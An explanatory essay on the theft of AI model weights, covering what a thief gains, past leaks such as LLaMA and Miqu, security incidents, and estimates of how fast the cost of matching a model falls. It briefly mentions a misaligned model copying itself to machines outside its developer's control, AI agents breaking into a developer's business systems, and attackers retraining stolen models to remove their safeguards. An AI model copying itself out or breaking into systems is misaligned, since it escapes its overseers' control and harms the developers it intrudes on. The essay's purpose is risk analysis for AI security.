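# Stolen AI model weights and the falling cost of matching them

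## What does someone who steals a model's weights get?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have billions of them. RAND, a US research organisation, described them in a 2024 report on protecting them as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Whoever has the file and suitable chips can run the model. Worry about theft centres on the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at a given date. (The "public frontier" leaves out models that developers have built but not released.)

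### Expensive to make, cheap to copy

A developer produces weights by training, which starts from random numbers. Software feeds the model text, compares its guess at the next token (a word or a piece of one) with the actual one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Further training turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Running the finished model to get answers or work from it is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

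The difference in compute between training and inference is easy to calculate for a model whose developer published the details. The largest version of LLaMA, which Meta built in early 2023, has 65 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, at six operations per weight per token, which gives 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.5 × 10²³ operations. According to Meta's paper, the run occupied 2,048 high-end chips for about three weeks. Inference takes roughly two operations per weight per token, so Meta could have generated about four trillion tokens of output with the same amount of arithmetic.

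All this produces 130 gigabytes of data, at two bytes per weight. An ordinary home computer can store that, and copying it takes minutes. Frontier models have since become far more expensive to train (Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million), while copying a file still costs next to nothing. A thief also avoids paying for the failed experiments before a training run and the salaries of the people who ran them, which the cost of the run itself doesn't include.

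A developer also cannot take back a stolen copy. When it runs a model on its own machines, it can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, add a filter or switch the model off. It can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's machines. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said in July 2026 of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, that the weights "cannot be withdrawn" once they are out. The same is true of weights that get out against the developer's will.

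### What the file contains and what it lacks

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its trained abilities, including any the developer had trained it to withhold. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series Situational Awareness argued that an adversary could match a developer's trillions of dollars and decades of work just by stealing this one file. That is nearly right for the use of the stolen model, but it overstates the thief's position in AI generally.

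Banerjee, in the short post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, says that the weights file reveals the model's architecture (how many layers the network has, how wide they are and how they connect) but not much else about how the developer made it. The file may not reveal even the whole architecture. One reply in the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* notes that a weights file at least lists its blocks of numbers and their sizes, usually with helpful names. The code that combines the blocks may be missing. Another participant guessed that working out the rest could take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novelties the developer had built in, a range too wide to be much use as an estimate. The participants also thought the question somewhat academic, because a thief who could take the weights could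 very likely take some of the code too. Banerjee says the same about trade secrets.

The weights file does not contain the training data in a form that a thief could simply read out and reuse. It also lacks the developer's research know-how, such as why the developer chose this design, which experiments failed and how to build the next model. A second RAND report, which extends the first from weights to what it calls algorithmic insights, describes that know-how as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. A thief who takes only the weights therefore misses most of it. Know-how is also much harder to protect than weights because it is so spread out, and an engineer who changes employers can legally take some of it along.

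Banerjee makes one exception, for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, because a thief could learn the developer's secrets by questioning it. A commenter on the post doubted that current frontier models are trained on such documents, and thought that questioning a model might not reveal the secrets even if they were.

The thief also gets none of the further training, fixes or successor models that the developer produces after the theft. The weights don't come with chips either. A frontier model needs specialised hardware to run at all, and a lot of it to serve many users or run many copies at once, so the thief saves the cost of training but still has to pay for inference.

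### Motives, and which of them need a new model

Banerjee describes the post as hastily written, and it relies on reasoning about incentives rather than evidence from actual thieves. It is still useful because some of the motives it lists weaken much faster than others over time.

The most obvious commercial use of a stolen model is to rent it out over the internet, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with theirs. Banerjee expects this to fail because a state such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price. The exception would be an unreleased model that offered better value than anything on sale, but that advantage would be short-lived, since the robbed company could release its own best model and serve it more cheaply.

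Banerjee imagines a thief selling the file to another government for $100 million or more, but gives reasons to doubt that price. The main reason is the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. If the lag is a couple of months, a buyer who waits that long gets much the same thing for free.

According to Banerjee, the best reason to steal a new model is to speed up one's own AI research. In the post's example, OpenAI internally uses a future model that makes research five times as fast, and a lagging country that stole it might get the same speed-up and take the lead. That conclusion seems too quick, because AI research needs chips for experiments as well as for running the model, and the chip shortage that would make a public service fail would limit this plan too. Some speed-up is still plausible, but only while the stolen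 model is better than what the thief can build or download. Banerjee thinks a model that does not speed up research may not be worth much to a state.

An attacker can also remove a stolen model's safeguards by retraining it until it no longer refuses requests, then use it for mass surveillance, weapons development or bioterrorism. The model only has to be good enough for the task, and one that is good enough in 2026 will still be good enough in 2030. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, though, an attacker doesn't need to steal weights, because they can strip the safeguards from a free download.

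Someone might also publish the weights out of conviction that AI should be open to all. A believer could do that with a model of any age, but the release adds to what the public can do only if the model beats the best open-weight model of the day. Banerjee doubts that states would do it, given the diplomatic cost of being caught. The developer could recognise its own model easily, for example by training in advance a hidden response to a secret phrase and then trying the phrase. (The post also lists a case with no human thief: a misaligned model that copies itself to machines outside its developer's control. How useful the copy is to a rival hardly matters there.)

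### Leaks, and the absence of a confirmed theft

The last two motives lead to opposite choices about secrecy, so it helps to distinguish a leak from a theft. A leak makes the weights public, while a theft gives them to one actor, who may keep them secret. In both cases the harm depends a good deal on how much earlier an actor gets a capability than it otherwise would have. A leak can give thousands of people a capability a few months early, whereas a theft might give it to a single government much further ahead of time, without anyone else knowing.

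The well-known public cases are leaks. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA and its weights to researchers it approved case by case. CyberScoop reported that a download link appeared on the message board 4chan the following month and spread quickly, after which anyone could get the model. Freely released models soon caught up. In May, MosaicML published a small model, MPT-7B, which it reported was as good as the smallest LLaMA. In July, Meta released Llama 2 for general download, and its largest version outscored the largest LLaMA. The leak therefore gave the public the largest LLaMA's abilities at most four and a half months early.

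The second case began in late January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that it scored close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that the model was Mistral's. He said an employee of an early customer had leaked it in a compressed form that runs on smaller machines. The model was also old. Mistral had made it by retraining Meta's Llama 2 and had finished the main training run in September 2023. According to The Decoder, it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open-weight model at the time, in most early user tests. Meta's Llama 3, free to download from April 2024, overtook it within three months of the leak.

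Neither model was at the frontier when it leaked, so these cases are weak evidence of what would happen if the world's best model leaked. They do show that a leaked model's lead over free alternatives can be short.

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, lists several other kinds of security failures, starting with a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. The most serious on its list came in April 2026, when a small group from a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 large technology firms because of its skill at hacking (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*). Access to a running model is different from holding its weights because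 the operator can end the access, although the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, calls the incident a leak.

Two more incidents followed in the autumn. AI agents belonging to Cathedral, a security startup, broke into Anthropic's business systems, but Anthropic said they did not reach model weights (Abdullahi, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, 2026). In October, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in a conference room. OpenAI said it had "no indications" so far that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026).

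The clean record is good evidence that no thief has published a frontier model, since a leak would be noticed. It is much weaker evidence that no thief holds a stolen copy, because a competent state that had stolen weights would have every reason to keep quiet. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the developers' defences as roughly adequate against criminals and insiders but not against states.

### The puzzle

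Suppose that a theft does happen. Two trends bear on how much it matters, and both come from the same progress in AI.

Each year a fixed investment buys more capability, which economists of AI call the performance effect. The leading developers use it to improve their models, while the stolen weights stay the same. The stolen model therefore falls further behind the frontier each month, and whatever advantage the thief hoped to gain over rivals shrinks.

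The second effect, the access effect, concerns a fixed capability instead of a fixed budget, and it works against the developer even if no one steals the weights. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data, keeps cutting the compute needed to train a model that reaches a given capability, such as a benchmark score or a task it can complete. As the compute required falls, more actors can afford to train such a model themselves. The catch-up rate is the factor by which this compute falls each year. With a catch-up rate of four, chosen for easy arithmetic, a capability that takes 16 units of training compute today takes four next year and one the year after. Real estimates are also several-fold a year.

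Some developers do not train their models from scratch. They use distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one and takes much less compute. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accuse six China-based firms of distilling American models on a large scale. Amodei wrote in Anthropic's July statement that distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of the American ones. Others could therefore reproduce a model's capability even if its weights were perfectly secure.

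Model weights can still be worth protecting even though a stolen copy loses value quickly and others will soon have a model as good. An old file can still be used to do a given harmful thing after it no longer gives its holder a lead over rivals. The access effect is not reassuring for a dangerous capability either, because secrecy may keep that capability from others only for the months they need to catch up.

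## How fast does the cost of reaching a fixed capability fall?

How many months others need depends mostly on the catch-up rate, which is how fast the training compute for a fixed capability falls. Estimates vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the power to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. A hundredfold fall would take a little over four years at the low end of that range and less than fourteen months at the high end.

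### Catching up and pushing the frontier

"Algorithmic progress" can mean the catch-up rate or progress at the frontier. Anyone can calculate the catch-up rate from the scores, compute and release dates of the models concerned. Progress at the frontier, the amount that better methods improve the best models at a given compute budget, is much harder to observe. Nobody has trained the model needed to measure it directly, which would combine 2019 methods with a 2026 compute budget.

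The two rates need not match, because a follower has help that the leader lacks. It knows that the capability is possible, often has a fair idea how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. At the frontier, training compute explained 80–90% of performance, and the compute behind the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period. The smallest training run that any major developer needed to reach a low fixed score (15%, after a correction for guessing) shrank 50-fold. Leaders moved ahead mostly by using more compute, while better methods reduced the compute needed to match their old results.

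Proliferation depends on the catch-up rate, since a model only has to be good enough for the harmful task, even if other models are better. *The Closing Window* also points out that as the compute requirement falls, governments become less able to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters. Developers can then train a dangerous model on clusters too small to be monitored, and eventually perhaps on a single consumer graphics chip.

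### Two ways of measuring

In the simpler method, a researcher picks a capability level and finds the first model known to have reached it, then each later model that did so with less compute than any before it. The researcher plots these models' compute (on a logarithmic scale) against their release dates and fits a line, whose slope is the catch-up rate for that level. They then repeat this at other levels and average the rates. This method requires few assumptions, but each line usually goes through fewer than ten models.

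The alternative is to fit a statistical model to all the data at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their results on 38 benchmarks. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, at its "high" setting, 2.65. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

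C = k × log F + b

Here F is compute, k is the capability gained per unit increase in log F, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, log F can fall by Δb/k with no loss of capability, so the compute required falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

k is hard to estimate because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and it's unclear which of the two made them better. The paper therefore estimates k within families of models that one developer trained at several sizes with the same recipe. Only three families had enough public data, all from Meta's LLaMA series, and they gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the annual factor is exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

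The result is very sensitive to that choice. Using k from a single family, the factor is 5 for the first LLaMA, 4 for LLaMA 2 and 20 for LLaMA 3.1. Estimating k from every model with known compute, instead of from families, gives 2.7, and a plain regression on compute and release date gives 20. All of these estimates use much the same data.

Statistical models of this kind often also assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly false. Anson Ho, who co-wrote several of these papers, reports in a newsletter for the research group Epoch AI that Parker Whitfill of the AI evaluator METR thinks the error could be large in either direction. The true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's own papers estimated.

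### The estimates

The usual starting point is a figure of about 3 times a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper by Ho and other co-authors that used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study.

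This is best read as history. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It stops before developers began to put serious effort into the later stages (post-training) and before the first reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* covers newer models, and its appendix uses the line-drawing method to check the main result. Ho and colleagues sorted models into ten overlapping bands of capability. The compute needed to reach a band fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. It fell fastest in two bands of fairly weak models, around the level of GPT-4 or below. In the two most capable bands, around the level of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, it only halved each year. Ho and colleagues consider the method quite unreliable, and the wide spread of results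 supports that view.

Aaron Scher nevertheless made it the main method of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He combined Epoch's estimates of training compute with scores on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. The index was then an average of ten benchmarks. The models he studied date from March 2023 to September 2025, so they include the first year of reasoning models.

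Scher's headline figure of 60 times a year is an average of the slopes, weighted by his own judgement. The median slope is 16 times a year, and it is the better guide because a few very steep slopes, including one of 30,000 times a year, pull up the average. Scher's overall estimate, which also takes account of earlier work, is 20 times a year, and he gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

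In February 2026, Ho's newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed all of these estimates, called the evidence "pretty shoddy", and settled on about 10× a year once post-training is included. Epoch AI's page *AI software progress*, which collects the group's work on the subject, listed no newer estimate as of November. In September, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, were still choosing between 3×, 3.5× and 10× a year. They noted that compute figures for models since 2024 are uncertain because developers have mostly stopped publishing them.

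| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (recalculated with newer data) |
| Ho and colleagues, statistical model | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, lines | Mostly pre-training | 10× (median) | 2–400× |
| MIRI (Scher), lines | Mostly pre-training, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted mean) | 2–200×, around an overall view of 20× |
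| Epoch AI, overall view | All training | 10× | 2–50× |

### Two Qwen models

Scher checked the 60-fold figure against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The older one, Qwen2.5-72B, has 72 billion weights, and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that training took 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher added a tenth for post-training, for a total of 8.6 × 10²⁴.

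Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months later. It has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion of them for any one token, so it takes very little compute to train for its size. Scher put its training compute at 7.8 × 10²³, one-eleventh of the older model's, and in its thinking mode it did better on the benchmarks. If the compute needed falls 57-fold a year (the unrounded headline figure), an elevenfold fall should take 7.1 months, which is close to the actual gap. At 3-fold a year, it should take over two years.

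The comparison is less impressive than it looks, partly because Scher picked two models that were close to the most efficient of their day. The newer model also generates far more tokens when it answers, about 60 million on the Intelligence Index against 8.5 million for the older one, and Scher estimates that the run cost about $38 instead of $3.40. The higher running cost therefore offset some of the saving in training, but not all of it. Scher also compared the two base models, before post-training taught the newer one to think at length, and found them very close. Even on that more cautious reading, an elevenfold saving in under eight months is well above 3 times a year.

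### A forecast and its outcome

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on 29 September 2025. The model scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index in Scher's data, and Epoch estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher also predicted that by 29 September 2026, the lowest training compute of any model scoring 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ operations, a twentieth as much. His 80% interval ran from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴.

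Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, criticized the analysis and offered a rival prediction of about 3 × 10²³, with an interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. That is a thirteenfold fall, which is not far from the author's estimate.

Nobody can now score the forecast as Scher wrote it, because Artificial Analysis has changed the index several times. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a later Alibaba model, scores 43 on version 4.0 (Doubleword's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*), 32 on version 4.1.1 (Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B vs MiMo-V2-Flash*) and only 19 on version 4.3 (Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B*). The model didn't get worse; as Raschka warns in a guide to the index, scores from different versions can differ because the tests changed.

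The same model still allows a rough answer. It came out on 16 April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B*, well before the forecast's deadline, and it also uses about 3 billion weights per token. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3, training took about 6.5 × 10²³ operations, a sixth as many as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The total would stay within Scher's interval with up to about 105 trillion tokens.

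It is less certain whether the model is as good as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Doubleword reports that it beats Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on the same day as the DeepSeek model, on benchmarks that Alibaba chose. Many other models have certainly passed the DeepSeek model. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* ranks it joint 100th of 242 on Epoch's capability index, though the ranking doesn't show which of the models above it were cheap to train.

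The true figure probably fell inside Scher's interval, but this is a weak test of his estimate because the interval spanned a factor of a hundred. A sixfold fall would be well short of his central guess of twentyfold, though the fall would be larger if a cheaper model also reached the same capability by September.

### How far to trust the numbers

A single bad data point can easily distort a trend line drawn through the models that used the least compute. If a database understates one model's compute, that model becomes a record-setter and steepens the line. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a fall of 200 times a year for this reason, until he corrected the entries for a couple of models. A wasteful first model also steepens the line, because it raises the starting point. The steepest line in his main results starts with Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. About a week later, Claude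 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute, a bigger drop than a week of improvement in methods could explain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has a similar case in GPT-5, which roughly matched Grok 4 with about a fifth of the compute a month after Grok 4's release. Extrapolated to a full year, that is a fall of more than 200 million times.

Shah argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, both widely seen as inefficient, accounted for most of Scher's result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average dropped from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah withdrew the claim, but still thought it was a bad sign that removing two models caused a drop of that size. He also agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catch-up. He and Scher disagree about how far above 3 the rate is.

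A deeper problem with using the model that needed the least compute at each level is that it may reflect one developer's skill more than progress in the field. Mertens and colleagues separated the two. Improvements shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5 times a year. Beyond those shared improvements, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Within a single company, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as models near the bottom. With small developers included, the least compute needed for the 15% score fell nearly 8,000-fold in little more than two years, compared with 50-fold without them. Somebody who relies on published methods can expect something closer to the shared rate, since the much higher figures describe what the most efficient developer achieved.

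The rate also seems to depend on the capability. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best score, or ceiling, that developers can expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. They fitted these ceilings to older models and checked them against newer ones. The old ceilings held on four of six benchmarks, with an error below 2%, but the ceiling in mathematics kept rising. These results are hard to reconcile with a tenfold fall in cost every year for all capabilities. Mertens and colleagues also found faster shared progress in mathematics, a factor of 11 over their period compared with 7.5, and suggest that some developers had worked on it specifically.

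The estimates barely cover dangerous capabilities. One of the 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Cybench, consists of hacking challenges, and none is about making weapons. The catch-up rate for help with a biological weapon could be well above or below the average.

Developers may also tune their models to the tests. If newer models benefit more from this than older ones, they look more capable than they are and the catch-up rate looks too high. Ho and colleagues found that models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers advertise than on benchmarks they don't, a difference small enough to be chance. With the paper's average k, 0.12 units corresponds to about a doubling of training compute. A one-off error of that size would matter a good deal to an estimate of 3 times a year but very little to one of 60.

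Missing post-training compute is a bigger and growing worry. Scher's figures mostly leave it out because it was under a tenth of the total for the great majority of his models. That assumption was already weakening when he wrote. Epoch says GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. DeepSeek also relied heavily on post-training for the final V3.2, which Artificial Analysis dates to 1 December 2025. According to Geopolitechs' *What DeepSeek V3.2 Really Tells Us*, the company kept the experimental version's design and added an enormous amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the software rewards its successes. An estimate based on weights and pre-training tokens would give the experimental and final versions the same compute. If a new model's post-training uses as much compute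 as its pre-training and nobody counts it, the fall in compute looks twice as large as it was.

Finally, reasoning models get some of their ability from extra inference, as the Qwen pair showed. Epoch estimates that the first of them brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Developers can switch to reasoning models only once, so a trend line that includes the switch will overstate how fast costs fall in later years. Scher replies that the extra inference hardly matters for catastrophic risks, because the inference needed for a single harmful task is cheap compared with what an attacker can spend. Shah thinks that is wrong for the hardest tasks current models can do, where running costs are significant.

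Most of these problems inflate the estimates, which is a reason to prefer Epoch's 10 over Scher's 20 for the most efficient developers. For anyone who depends on published methods, 3 or 4 is a safer estimate.

### Gains that need a large training run

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that an improvement is worth more to some developers than to others, whereas all of the estimates so far treat it as worth the same to everyone. Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with older and newer designs and measured how much compute each needed. The most important comparison was between the LSTM, the standard design for language models until about 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it and is used in nearly all language models today.

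The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. In Epoch's summary, it was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The other big gain that depended on scale came from a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between more weights and more data. Most of the other improvements tested were small and helped about as much at any scale.

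*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from early 2026, explains how this can mislead. Suppose the efficiency multiplier from switching to the Transformer was ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018. A developer who switched in 2018 and then changed only the size of its training runs would appear to have made another tenfold algorithmic improvement by 2025. The usual statistics would show steady progress without any new inventions.

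Small developers gain less from this kind of progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that pre-training efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Over five years, those rates compound to about eightfold for a small developer and nearly a hundredfold for a large one. This dependence on scale may also slow the fall in the cost of reaching a fixed capability. As the capability becomes cheaper, the training runs that produce it get smaller, so they benefit less from later improvements that work only at large scale.

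The evidence for this is still thin. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 10²³ operations from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸, a hundred thousand times fewer. Their small-scale figure may also be too low. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, yet Cunningham and colleagues say algorithmic progress has since cut the training time needed to match it 700-fold, or 2.5-fold a year.

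Scale also can't explain the recent estimates. Scher's models all came after both of the big changes, and the cheapest of them still improved by 16 times a year or more. Ho thinks that better data accounts for most of this improvement. He gives the example of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart. At 10 times a year, the later model should be about a million times as efficient, and it is hard to believe that changes in design alone could achieve that. Over the same period, developers moved from raw web pages to text that they filter carefully, buy from experts or generate with other models. Such data helps small training runs as well as large ones, provided that small actors can get it.

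### Cheaper chips

The estimates above measure the number of operations. The cost in money falls faster because each operation also gets cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses a lower figure from Epoch, 1.3.

The essay also reports that OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, a small project called nanochat matched its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The essay roughly estimates that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5, and more efficient use of the chips for 2.5. By that estimate, most of the saving came from sources other than cheaper hardware, even for a model this small.

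The two effects multiply. Suppose a training run costs $100 million today and chips improve by a factor of 1.4 each year. Matching the result three years from now would cost about $1.3 million with a catch-up rate of 3, and about $36,000 with a rate of 10.

Both figures cover only the final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments and other unreleased work. A follower who already has a good recipe can skip most of those experiments, but one without it must pay for experiments too. The catch-up rate does not measure how fast that additional cost is falling.

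## How quickly does a stolen model fall behind the frontier?

We can measure how fast a stolen model loses its advantage by comparing it with the best model of the day or by checking when an equally good model becomes free to download.

### Distance from the best model

Epoch AI tracks the frontier with a capability index that combines scores from many benchmarks, much like the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then gives each model the single score that best predicts its results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

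The highest score among models without reasoning rose by about 6 points a year. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, so a copy of GPT-5 stolen on its release day would have been 12.5 points behind after ten months.

The record score rises in jumps, however. When Epoch collected its data at the start of September, no public model had yet beaten Fable 5, although the trend line had reached 165. A thief who stole Fable 5 in June would still have had the top-scoring public model almost three months later.

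METR's time horizon is easier to grasp than index points. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the frontier's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. A stolen model's horizon stays the same, so it is about a third of the frontier's after six months and about a tenth after a year.

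These fractions are more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount cancels out when two models are compared. If the doubling time were 10% longer or shorter, then after a year the frontier's tasks would be about 8 or 13 times as long as the stolen model's, instead of 10. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

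Both measures rely heavily on work that software can check automatically, such as coding and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much where checking is harder. METR tested some of this harder-to-check work by asking models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A stolen model probably falls behind more slowly at work like this, since even the newest models are still bad at it.

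### When a free model catches up

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months for the year so far.

For the first estimate, Epoch drew one line through the best closed models and another through the best open-weight models, then averaged the time lag between them. The unrounded figure was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, whereas Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model of mid-2024.

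For the second estimate, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and looked for the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch re-estimated them many times from resampled benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as level with the leading model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

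This generous rule explains most of the mismatch between the gap in points and the gap in months. The average gap in score over the same period was 8 points, which the frontier takes almost seven months to gain at 14 points a year, yet Epoch's lag is only four months. The gap in points includes every difference in score, while the gap in months ignores differences small enough to be noise. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. The remaining difference of about a month is unsurprising, because the frontier moves in jumps and the 14-point trend is an average over almost two years.

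The measured lag of Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, depends on the rule used. In Epoch's May data, K2.6 scored 151.6, above GPT-5 but below Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. The strict rule measures the lag from Gemini 3 Pro's release on 18 November, which gives five months. If the two-point difference is treated as noise, the lag runs from 11 December, when GPT-5.2 took the lead, and is just over four months.

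Hacking tests mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its findings, lists GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, as the best open-weight model on its hacking index as of October 2026. GLM-5.3 matched the score that the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. The page also gives a lag of about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

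In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a slightly shorter lag in hacking. It put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models from the first nine months of 2025. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, and Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested the models in simulated networks, including one where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

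The lag could still plausibly be longer for long attacks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also places the closed models' remaining advantage mostly in sustaining long operations reliably, and less in basic hacking knowledge. AISI cautioned that its figure does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch's longer lag in October may indicate that those jumps are harder to match, but the two organisations used different tests.

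Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models in 2026 were roughly 8 to 10 months behind closed models on those with private questions and 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions. Each lag is the time between a closed model first passing a threshold, say 50% on one benchmark, and an open-weight model passing it, so the calculation needs no index. Epoch suspects that open-weight developers tune their models to public tests more aggressively than closed developers do. If so, the private results are the better guide to real work. The private lags may be somewhat too high, however, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often use outside companies to run the open-weight models, and those companies sometimes run them badly.

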